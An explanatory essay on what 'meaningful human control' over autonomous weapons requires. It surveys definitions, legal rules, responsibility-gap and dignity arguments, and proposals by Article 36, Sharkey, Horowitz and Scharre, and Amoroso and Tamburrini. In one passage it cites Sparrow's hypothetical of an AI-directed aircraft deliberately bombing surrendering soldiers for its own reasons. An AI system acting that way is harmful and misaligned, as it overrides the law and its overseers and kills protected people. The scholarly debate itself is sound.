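# What counts as meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

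## What are autonomous weapons, and what does it mean to keep them under human control?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons have existed for decades, and governments have debated for more than ten years whether newer ones require new law. Much of the debate is about "meaningful human control", the kind and degree of human control a weapon needs for its use to be acceptable. Many governments, campaigners and philosophers agree that people must keep autonomous weapons under such control, but they disagree about what it requires. Some say a person must approve every attack. Others would accept limits on where, when and against what the weapon may operate, and some philosophers focus instead on how well the weapon's behaviour fits human reasons.

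### Selecting and attacking

A weapon counts as autonomous when a machine both selects a target and attacks it. Specialists call these two tasks critical functions, and military writers call the second "engaging" the target. Human Rights Watch, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), describes such systems as working from sensor processing rather than human input. The person who switches the weapon on may therefore not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026.

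The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. Once the crew has put it in automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming object, its computer compares the object's track with preset criteria, and the gun fires if the track meets them. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign organisation Article 36 cited the Phalanx as a weapon already in operation. It also set out the usual argument that such systems are lawful because the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where or for how long the system runs.

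A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in striking it. Many models leave the choice of target to an operator who watches a video feed. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, selects its own target by searching for the signals of air-defence radars, then dives on the source. The better-known Reaper drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a remote crew commands every weapon release.

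A weapon can be autonomous in this sense and still involve people. The United States Department of Defense, in 2023 wording that Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts a system as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. A system can also count as autonomous when people choose the type of target in advance, according to the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Sari (2026) goes further and argues that no weapon fully automates target selection, since people narrow the possible targets by operational and legal criteria before the machine finds anything. Sari would define these weapons by how operator and system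 divide the tasks.

Lundgren and Wood point out that this wide definition covers landmines and, on a literal reading, even a chatbot that picks out social-media users and "engages" them with propaganda. They still use it as a starting point, but restrict it to machines that work properly or would do so if repaired, and leave people to add detail for particular purposes. Narrow definitions also have problems. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this was the aim. The wide definition is more useful for a question about control because it includes weapons that people already operate. States have moved in the same direction. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026)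 reported that the convention's 128 member states agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026. These elements also describe a weapon by what it can do without an operator's intervention.

### Who does what

The commander is the person who has authority over the operator and decides to use the weapon, including where, when and for what purpose to attack. In a small unit, the same person may be both commander and operator.

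The operator is the person who launches the weapon, supervises it, or can stop it while it is in use. An operator may do all three or only one. On a ship with a Phalanx, the operator is a crew member at a console.

The developer designs and builds the weapon, perhaps years before anyone fires it. The developer also decides which sensor readings will count as a target and what the operator will see on the screen. The commander and the operator usually cannot change those choices during a battle.

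Specialists also sort weapons by the operator's place in a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, selects and fires. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only after a person approves each attack, so strictly speaking it is not autonomous.

With a human on the loop, the weapon acts on its own, but a person can override it. The Phalanx in automatic mode is an example, because its crew can switch it off. The override is more useful when the crew has more time and information.

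A weapon is off the loop when no human can intervene after launch. The Harpy is the standard example. People must exercise any control over it before they launch it.

### The rules that any attack must meet

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, already applies to all of these weapons. Much of the argument about control is over who will apply three of that law's rules, and when.

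The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to attack only combatants and military objects, and to tell these from civilians and civilian objects. A weapon that searches for tanks could attack a tractor of similar size and heat.

The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. No formula determines when harm becomes excessive. Article 36 argued that deciding this takes moral judgment, and that a better computer would therefore not "solve" the problem.

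The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The ability to stop a weapon is therefore a legal matter as well as a technical one.

### Where the phrase came from

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2012) described "fully autonomous weapons" as a future technology, which some military and robotics experts expected within 20 to 30 years. In March 2013, Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control".

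Article 36, named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, compared the minister's promise with the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine. A 2011 doctrine note had described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and this could be entirely legal if someone could show that the system had assessed the legal principles properly.

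The government had therefore promised human control, but its doctrine did not rule out attacks that no human had individually authorised. Article 36 concluded that the government needed to specify what its promise meant. It observed that some person always sets some parameters of a mission, but "that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, which would require at least information, a positive action by the operator and accountability. Article 36 published the paper on 23 April 2013, while hosting the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its announcement, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

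As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" caught on, people began to drop its last three words. By 2014 UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, had noticed that some people meant control over weapon systems and others meant control over the critical functions. The difference matters in practice because a navy could have excellent control over its stock of weapons, with locked magazines and a strict chain of command, and still have little control over what one of them hits. Even the full phrase is imprecise, because a single attack in the legal sense may include several targets, and lawyers have not settled how far apart in distance or time those targets may be.

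In a briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. The point became one of two premises that Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, put before diplomats in Geneva as the basis of the whole idea:

1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
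2. A human who presses a "fire" button because a computer has indicated it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

The first premise describes what people will accept, and someone who thinks machines could come to fight more lawfully than soldiers might ask why general opinion should decide the matter. The second is about what control is, and it is harder to dispute, because a person who would press the button whatever the screen showed only delays the process. Together the premises rule out a weapon with nobody in charge and a weapon with a person in charge in name only. They don't settle the cases in between, as Roff and Moyes knew. On their account, "meaningful" is mainly a marker for a standard that policymakers have yet to define, and where the line falls will be a political choice.

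### Commandeering and checking

*Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) argues that the word "control" has too many meanings to be clear on its own. An engineer who hears that a human is in control of an automated vehicle may picture sensors and actuators in a feedback loop, while a lawyer may think of authority that one party has granted to another. Smith finds "in the loop" similarly unclear and would rather people describe the system they intend, including its goals, its inputs, and the authority of each human and machine in it.

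He distinguishes two kinds of control. Commandeering something means having full command of what it does, while checking it means being able to limit or veto what it would otherwise do. A driver with both hands on the wheel of an old car commandeers it. A passenger with an emergency brake can only check it. She can stop the car but cannot choose its destination.

Road traffic law illustrates the difference between the two senses of control. Two treaties require that drivers be able to control their vehicles at all times, which raised doubts in Europe about whether automated driving was compatible with them. States amended one of the treaties so that a vehicle system satisfies the requirement if the driver can override it or switch it off. The requirement had seemed to demand command, but under the amendment a veto is enough. Smith adds that being able to control something differs from actually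 controlling it. A driver who is asleep, for example, is not controlling the vehicle even if the off-switch works.

Smith suggests that meaningful human control falls somewhere between a bare veto and full command. A bare veto is too little, because a combatant must do more to initiate a lethal attack than fail to stop it. Full command is more than the idea requires. There must be an informed human decision to kill, but that decision need not be enough by itself, since a machine might also hold a veto. Smith's examples include smart locks on guns and software that blocks fire on hospitals. He worries that a principle of human control, if understood as unfettered human authority, would count against such devices even though they might save lives.

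Because of this distinction, two governments can both promise human control and mean incompatible things. One may mean that a person decides on every attack, while the other may mean that a person is able to stop an attack.

### A munition, an operator and a penalty

An invented case illustrates these terms. A commander launches a munition that searches for armoured vehicles in a 10 km by 10 km area for 60 minutes. An operator watches a screen that shows each target the munition's software selects. She has 15 seconds to abort each attack. If she does nothing, the munition attacks.

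This is an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop, even though the commander chooses the target type and the operator can override an attack. The commander decides whether to launch, what to hunt, where and for how long, but does not pick out any particular vehicle. The operator can only stop an attack. She cannot send the munition after a vehicle it has ignored, and the attack goes ahead if she does nothing. Roff and Moyes's second premise is that someone who presses a button to fire without understanding is not exercising control. Much the same reasoning applies to an operator who lets an attack proceed without understanding. On Smith's account, even an attentive operator falls short if she only lets an attack happen, so the informed decision to kill would have to come from the commander, who made it before anyone had seen the target.

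Penalties can also influence whether the operator aborts an attack. A rule that removes her from her post for aborting an attack that a later review judges valid gives her a reason to let doubtful attacks through, while a rule that punishes her for letting an unlawful attack proceed gives her a reason to stop it. A force could adopt either rule or both. Neither changes the machine, the abort button or the 15 seconds she has, and whoever wrote the rule may be in another country and never see a target.

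Whether the operator controls the weapon and whether the official who set the penalty controls it are separate questions, because the official does not necessarily gain whatever control the operator loses. With Smith's vetoes, several parties can check the same attack at once. Control may also be lost without anyone gaining it. If the operator is so afraid of losing her post that she never aborts an attack, she may no longer be exercising any judgment over the attacks. The official who frightened her knows nothing of the vehicle on the screen, and may not be exercising any either.

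## What is human control supposed to achieve?

Much of the disagreement about meaningful human control comes from disagreement about what the control is for. An operator who never aborts an attack, for example, is useless for catching the software's mistakes. She may still be adequate if her superiors want somebody to answer for the attack afterwards, though this is perhaps unfair to her.

Daniele Amoroso, a scholar of international law, and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini give the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing them excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", the human makes it possible for a court to convict someone if the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and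 property. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that control is meaningful only if humans fill all three roles whenever they use a weapon. This is demanding because each role rests on a separate argument, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

### Keeping attacks lawful and catching malfunctions

Machines make mistakes that people would not. Testers have used deliberately misleading inputs to make image-recognition software mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Amoroso and Tamburrini infer that a good average is not enough, because a weapon might attack civilians less often than soldiers do and still make a disastrous error that anyone watching would have caught. Circumstances also change after launch. While a Harpy is in the air, the enemy can drive a mobile radar from open country to a spot beside a hospital.

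If human control is meant to prevent such errors, its effectiveness is open to question. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023), a professor of international law, argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, feels no harmful emotions and reliably does what he intends. According to Heller, decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists. Biases, fear and fatigue distort people's decisions, most of all in dangerous and uncertain situations such as combat.

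In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) restates his position that a force may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers. The state that wants to use the weapon must show that it can. He thinks such weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

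Heller's case rests partly on the law itself, because many of its rules depend on what an attacker can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller thinks machines may eventually recognise such signs better than people do. He concedes that some situations need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

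Bo, one of the critics Heller answers, objects that nobody can properly compare the two error rates because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. She adds that a weapon's accuracy on test data may not predict its accuracy in a new battle. Heller replies that training has the same limits for soldiers, since no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death.

Even if Heller is right about soldiers, comparing a soldier with a machine does not settle whether the machine should have a supervisor. Suppose that soldiers wrongly hit civilians in five attacks out of 100, and that the weapon alone does so in two. The weapon passes his test. Now add an operator who can only veto attacks, and who catches one of the two mistakes. Her anger and fear cannot cause an extra attack, because she cannot start one. She can still do serious harm by stopping an attack that should go ahead, such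 as one against a missile approaching a ship. She may also catch nothing if she trusts the software too much (automation bias). The case for a supervisor is therefore good where people can spot the machine's errors in the time they have, but human control needs a different justification where they can't.

### Having someone to hold responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave such a reason years before "meaningful human control" became a slogan. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow asked whom we should try in this case, and concluded that there is nobody. Writers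 on the subject call this the responsibility gap, a term that Matthias introduced in 2004. The argument has five steps:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and for civilian deaths in particular.
2. The people who programmed a sufficiently autonomous weapon do not fairly bear responsibility for its atrocities, unless they were negligent.
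3. The officer who ordered its use does not either.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility.
5. Nobody can, therefore, and it is unethical to send such a weapon to war.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by appealing to respect. If nobody answers for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and the reasons for it. He also makes the practical argument that prosecuting war crimes is pointless if nobody can identify the people responsible.

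The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyer took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

The officer seems a better candidate for blame, since we hold officers responsible when they decide to fire artillery and the shells land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose where to land. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but do not determine it, so blaming him means holding him responsible for something he did not control.

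The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine, but to hold it responsible we must be able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks we can only punish something whose suffering would move us to sympathy. A machine of that kind would be a moral person. Its death in battle would concern us as much as a soldier's, so we would gain nothing by sending it in a soldier's place. He compares the machines he has in mind to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them, but who cannot be held responsible themselves.

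Sparrow's argument concerns future systems that act on something like beliefs and values of their own. He regards existing autonomous weapons as similar to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so a munition that targets armoured vehicles by fixed criteria probably falls outside his argument. Amoroso and Tamburrini's version applies more widely. Conviction for a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and a commander whose weapon makes a bizarre error of perception could plausibly claim that he had neither. This can happen with a fairly simple weapon if its surroundings are complicated enough.

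Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that Sparrow's idea of autonomy is too strict. Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, for ends of its own, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman replies that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. They have always shared responsibility with their commanders. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her family. Green had told a combat stress team four times in one screening that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and the army kept him on duty. Schieman blames both Green and the superiors who let him keep serving when he plainly couldn't be trusted to distinguish combatants from civilians. An officer who deploys a machine despite its known limits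 would be at fault in a similar way.

The comparison works best when there were warning signs. It helps less when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still did something nobody had foreseen. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This partly answers the worry about fairness, since the person has agreed to it. But it gives the relatives only part of what Sparrow says they are owed. They learn who accepted responsibility, but that person may have had no reasons concerning the death.

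Unlike Sparrow, who considers the candidates one at a time, Miller (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, considers them together. In his example, a soldier reports a man digging, apparently to plant a bomb. A drone crew studies video of the man and concludes that the soldier is right. Their commander gives the order and the operator fires. Miller calls this a joint action, because each person does his or her part in the belief that together they will achieve a shared end. Each is responsible for that part and also, jointly with the others, for the death. Collective responsibility in this sense belongs to the individuals, not to "the army" as something separate from them.

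Miller adds that armed forces can close gaps in responsibility by redesigning people's roles. If they assign duties to analysts, operators and commanders before the fighting starts, there will be someone whose job it was to prevent a failure when one occurs. Those who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible for the harm that results.

Assigning responsibility in a job description is not enough, however. A force could write that the operator answers for every attack, even if she has no time to assess any of them. She would then be like Sparrow's officer, who takes the blame for what he could not control. Miller recognizes this problem and says that both the roles and the equipment must enable people to exercise moral judgment responsibly. With that condition, his reply is a good one for weapons like those in use today. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen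 in every war. He objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find a responsible person, but one can usually be found if commanders understand their weapons and restrict their use accordingly.

### The dignity of the people attacked

Even if a weapon never malfunctioned and a general could fairly be held responsible for everything it did, many people would still object to letting it kill anyone, usually on grounds of human dignity. They argue that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth, so when it kills a person it treats that person as an object. Sparrow makes a related argument about respect. He holds that even enemies in war must acknowledge each other as persons, and that when a machine launches an attack, in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die. The role of the "moral agency enactor" is to ensure that a person makes that decision.

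Critics reply that ordinary weapons are no better. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow, calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, agrees that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but says that other weapons and technologies do too, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that anyone who wants to prohibit these weapons on grounds of dignity must identify a property that all of them have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. Supporters of prohibition have struggled to agree on one.

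The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems* quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre as saying that combatants have no tradition of granting their enemies a right to a dignified death. This is true, but it doesn't answer the better arguments from dignity, which are about who decides that people will die rather than how they die.

It is hard to say what is special about that decision, because people also decide to program and deploy an autonomous weapon (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025, *Programmed to Obey*). If they do so for a lawful attack on a legitimate target, it is unclear what separates their decision morally from a soldier's. It is even less clear if the soldier fires at coordinates sent by a distant command centre. Shany and Shereshevsky think the difference is that the soldier can decide against an attack that the law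 allows.

### The freedom to refrain

The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on this discretion, and they assume for the sake of argument that machines can follow the law at least as well as people.

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot, but he also felt that a man holding up his trousers was no longer a "Fascist", only a fellow creature. The political philosopher Michael Walzer collected this story and others like it, about five men who declined to kill an enemy they could lawfully have killed. An autonomous weapon guided only by the law would have fired at the same target.

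Shany and Shereshevsky regard the sense that the outcome is still open as part of human dignity, and they think people on the battlefield lose it when such choices disappear. The attacker can no longer change his mind, and the person under attack can no longer hope that he will. In their view, restraint disappears too. The law sets an upper limit on violence, and armies normally stay below it because they do not attack everyone they may. If machines attack every lawful target they find, a war could become much more destructive without a single violation.

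Shany and Shereshevsky want a human who can intervene during the attack. They would set this requirement aside if machines dramatically reduced suffering. They also concede that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their case, though they see little sign that states plan to build one.

Commanders can also show restraint, for instance by ordering a weapon to ignore retreating vehicles. Such an order would save lives and address much of the worry about machines attacking everything the law allows. But it works only for situations the commander foresees, and nobody writing orders would have foreseen a case like George Orwell's, when he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran.

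A harder problem is that soldiers act under orders. Even if the law of war does not oblige a soldier to kill a lawful target, her commander can order her to, and armed forces punish people who disobey lawful orders. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge the "significant organizational and sociological pressures" on soldiers, but maintain that a soldier can still refuse to pull the trigger. Miller agrees that operators under orders choose freely, although he allows that their responsibility may be diminished. His examples of attacks an operator should refuse are an unlawful one and one for which there is no time to consult the commander. They do not include refusing out of mercy towards a lawful target, which is the case that matters here.

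Orwell's situation also made it unusually easy to hold fire. His account mentions no order to shoot that particular man, and a poor shot who didn't fire would have had little to explain. An operator whose console records every abort has much more to explain. She is still physically able to refuse, but whether that is enough freedom depends on how a threat affects a choice. So the argument supports human control only where armed forces leave their people some real discretion, and it gives little support to using a human who has orders to approve every lawful target.

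Heller also objects that arguments from compassion account for only the better half of human nature. Soldiers can feel hatred as well as pity. Orwell spared a man because he could depart from the rules, and the same ability has let other soldiers murder civilians. In his later article, Heller adds that choosing not to kill when killing is lawful is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, complain that he "pathologizes the human agent in war", a phrase Heller quotes. He answers that he is reporting what psychologists have found.

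Shany and Shereshevsky avoid part of this objection because they value the choice to spare an enemy whatever emotion lies behind it, even if it is made on a whim. But a soldier who can spare a lawful target can also kill an unlawful one, and five stories about mercy cannot show how often soldiers do each. A partial solution is to let either the machine's rules or the human block an attack, as with Smith's smart locks. The human could then spare people but could not use that weapon to kill anyone the rules protect. This would preserve Orwell's choice and remove some opportunities for murder. It would not resolve Heller's doubt about whether sparing lawful targets does any good in the long run.

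### What the controller needs

To keep attacks lawful, a controller has to know what the weapon responds to, how it tends to fail and what is near the target, and she has to be able to stop an attack in time. For this purpose, it does not matter whether anyone could put her on trial or whether she would ever spare a lawful target.

Answerability requires a person whose duties covered the decision, who knew or should have known what might follow, and who could have decided otherwise. That person does not have to monitor the weapon in real time. A commander who launches a munition that cannot be recalled over an empty desert can answer for the result, much as an artillery officer answers for a shell.

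The dignity argument requires a moral agent who decides to kill and understands what that means. It is less clear how specific the decision must be. A commander who launches a munition against a type of vehicle has decided to attack whoever is in such vehicles, but has not made a decision about the particular people who will die. He meets the requirement only if the more general decision is enough.

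To be free to refrain from an attack, an operator must have a free choice while the target is in view. She needs the power to stop the attack and the freedom to use that power even when the attack is lawful. She also needs to see more than a symbol marked "armoured vehicle", which would not show her any reason for mercy.

Penalties affect these requirements differently. Punishing the operator for letting an unlawful attack proceed makes her more accountable. But removing her from her post for aborting a valid attack punishes her for the kind of restraint Orwell showed when he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running while holding up his trousers.

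## Must a person approve, or be able to stop, each attack?

The most familiar standard of meaningful human control requires a person to decide about each attack shortly before it happens. Its supporters disagree about whether that person must choose the target herself, approve a target the machine has chosen, or only have the chance to stop the attack. They also disagree about how much she must know and how much time she needs. If she has neither knowledge nor time, approving an attack does not give her control over it.

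### Information, action and accountability

Article 36 spelled out its three requirements for control over an individual attack as follows:

- Information: the operator and the people who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the reason the system has suggested a particular object, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that place.
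- Action: the attack should begin only if an operator does something positive to start it.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

In the invented case of the armoured-vehicle munition, the operator's screen determines whether she has adequate information in her 15 seconds. If it shows only a symbol and a position, she does not know why the software picked that object. The munition seems to fail the action requirement outright, because it attacks if she does nothing.

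The commander could reply that he took the positive action when he launched the munition, and that everything it hits in its hour-long search belongs to one attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several objects, but said that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. Hitting several tanks in a column on an open road might be one attack, but hitting a tank in a field after five minutes and another beside a school after 50 minutes is two, and the commander cannot have considered the school when he launched.

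A promise that a person authorises every attack can also be interpreted loosely. According to a British government statement in Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*, a human authorises every release of weapons in British operations, even by defensive systems such as the Phalanx. When the Phalanx is in automatic mode, that can be true only if switching it to that mode counts as authorising everything it then shoots at.

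### Five levels of control

Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, starts from the psychology of reasoning. People use fast, automatic reasoning to ride a bicycle or play tennis, but a diplomatic decision takes slow deliberation. Deliberation needs attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt and fills gaps with a plausible story. For example, an observer can mistake people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles, or think a man firing a gun is hostile because they haven't noticed the wolf that is after his goats.

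Noel Sharkey, who wrote as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, then sorts weapons by how much of the decision they leave to a person:

| Level | What the person does | Noel Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if she really deliberates |
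| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's choice | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Nothing, because the program selects and attacks | Unacceptable |

He objects to level 3, where the weapon waits for a person's approval, even though many people would regard having a human in the loop as the safe option. His concern is automation bias, since a person who receives a finished answer may not look for evidence against it. He has a similar worry about level 2 when the program ranks its list, because a hurried operator may take whatever is at the top.

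The munition is at level 4, which he objects to because a short deadline strengthens automation bias and because the attack goes ahead by default. International humanitarian law has presumptions that protect civilians in cases of doubt, but at level 4 an operator who is still in doubt when her time runs out has in effect permitted the attack. The same happens if she faints or her data link fails, whereas a level 3 weapon would not fire. The second objection is stronger because it applies however alert and well trained she is.

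He rejects level 3 too quickly. If choosing from a list can be acceptable when the operator has time to deliberate, it is hard to see why approving a single target can't be. Someone with ten minutes, live video and a telephone line to troops near the target may examine one suggestion more carefully than another operator examines a list of six. His own conditions for meaningful control are a better guide than the level numbers, and an operator at level 3 could meet all of them. The commander or operator should be fully aware of the target area, notice and react to changes, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to think about the target and the likely harm, and be able to suspend the attack quickly.

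### Can the standard be too demanding?

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had presented very similar conditions to diplomats in 2014. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, replied that hardly any weapon in history would meet those conditions. Soldiers have attacked without a full picture of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can stop a stone once it has left a sling. If human control in this sense has almost never existed in war, they argued, its absence does little to show what is new about autonomous weapons.

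They agree that pressing a button is not enough for meaningful human control. In their example, a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, firing a weapon each time without judging whether the attack is lawful or appropriate. A fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft too far away to see does make that judgment. Sensors and computers supply everything he knows about the target, and he may have only seconds, but he combines that information with what he knows about his missile and the wider situation.

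Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people already use weapons and proposed three components of meaningful control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

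No one person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the officers and lawyers who approved it, and each person is responsible for their own part. A person does not have to approve each target either. When Horowitz and Scharre wrote, at least 30 countries had defensive systems that fired at incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft without a separate human command, while a crew supervised and could switch them off.

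By these standards, the armoured-vehicle munition might be under control even without its operator. The commander would have to understand how it recognises a tank, and know the 100 square kilometres it searches well enough to be confident that they contain no bus or tractor it could mistake for one. It is disputed whether limits fixed before launch are enough to keep such a weapon under control.

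The appeal to history is a good reply to the demand for complete awareness, but a weaker one to the demand for a way to stop the attack. Very little can change in the few seconds a sling stone is in the air, but the munition searches for an hour, and the commander's information is 50 minutes old by the time it finds its last target. An abort option becomes more valuable the longer a weapon searches, so the lack of one on slings is a weak reason to do without one here. Roff and Moyes, more cautiously, leave open how far current military practice, with its own limits on human control, should determine what people expect in future.

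*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) compares official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 to find what the rival proposals share. It identifies five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Weaponeering is the military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target, and context control means limiting the circumstances in which the weapon operates.

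For this munition, the commander has to know that its software may confuse a tractor with a tank, and whether farmers are working in the area (awareness). He decides whether to use it or a weapon that leaves the choice of target to a person (weaponeering), and he sets the 10 km square and the 60 minutes (context control). He can then estimate what the munition will hit (predictability) and fairly answer for the result (accountability). A reviewer of the article read Kwik as saying that predictability and accountability are goals of control, not parts of it. That seems right, since being accountable for a weapon does not give a commander control over it.

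Most of this work comes before launch. The operator's 15 seconds matter mainly for awareness, which Kwik says can fail in three ways: the controller may not understand the system, may trust it too much, or may know too little about the surroundings to intervene correctly.

### Stricter rules for more dangerous uses

Most of these proposals set one standard for every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, think this is a mistake, because a rule loose enough to allow missile defences that nobody objects to would permit too much in a city. They would instead vary the required level of human control, as long as people always guard against failures, answer for violations and make the moral decisions.

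They borrow Noel Sharkey's levels of human control with some changes. At their level 4, a supervisor can override the weapon and abort the attack, but they drop the short time limit from the definition. Their default for all weapons is level 1 or 2. States could agree internationally on exceptions, written as if-then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control.

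Missile defence is the clearest exception. If a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are orderly enough, a supervisor with a veto is sufficient. A ship's crew may not have time to approve each shot, and a missile has no life or dignity to protect. Amoroso and Tamburrini's earlier *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* adds that such systems may need special displays. For example, the screen could colour each incoming object by how closely it resembles known projectiles, to alert the crew to anything unusual.

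Suppose the commander sends the armoured-vehicle munition over a town. It attacks vehicles with people inside, it searches for targets in flight instead of striking ones planners have already mapped, and civilians are moving around beneath it. It also loiters, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. These factors all favour level 1 or 2, so a 15-second veto is not enough. To comply, the manufacturer would have to alter the munition to offer possible targets and wait for the operator to choose one. Even over an empty desert, Amoroso and Tamburrini would want at least level 3, because someone has to check whether the people in the vehicle are wounded or trying to surrender.

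The history of the Brimstone, a British missile, suggests that armed forces sometimes reach the same conclusion. An early version could only search for its own targets inside a box that the operator had marked out. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that lets a person pick out the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini contrast searching a box with firing several missiles at a particular line of tanks, which they count as level 1. A human has chosen those tanks, although the missiles may divide them among themselves.

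In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) say that the human control needed varies with the setting and with the abilities of the people and machines available. They too reject the idea that a weapon is simply under control or not.

The differentiated approach is the most convincing of the proposals here, and it answers the objection that a strict standard would outlaw accepted weapons. But its exception for missile defence relaxes control because the targets have nobody on board. This is safe for aircrew only if the machine, or a crew with enough time to correct it, can tell a missile from an aeroplane. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, American Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people by Noel Sharkey's count.

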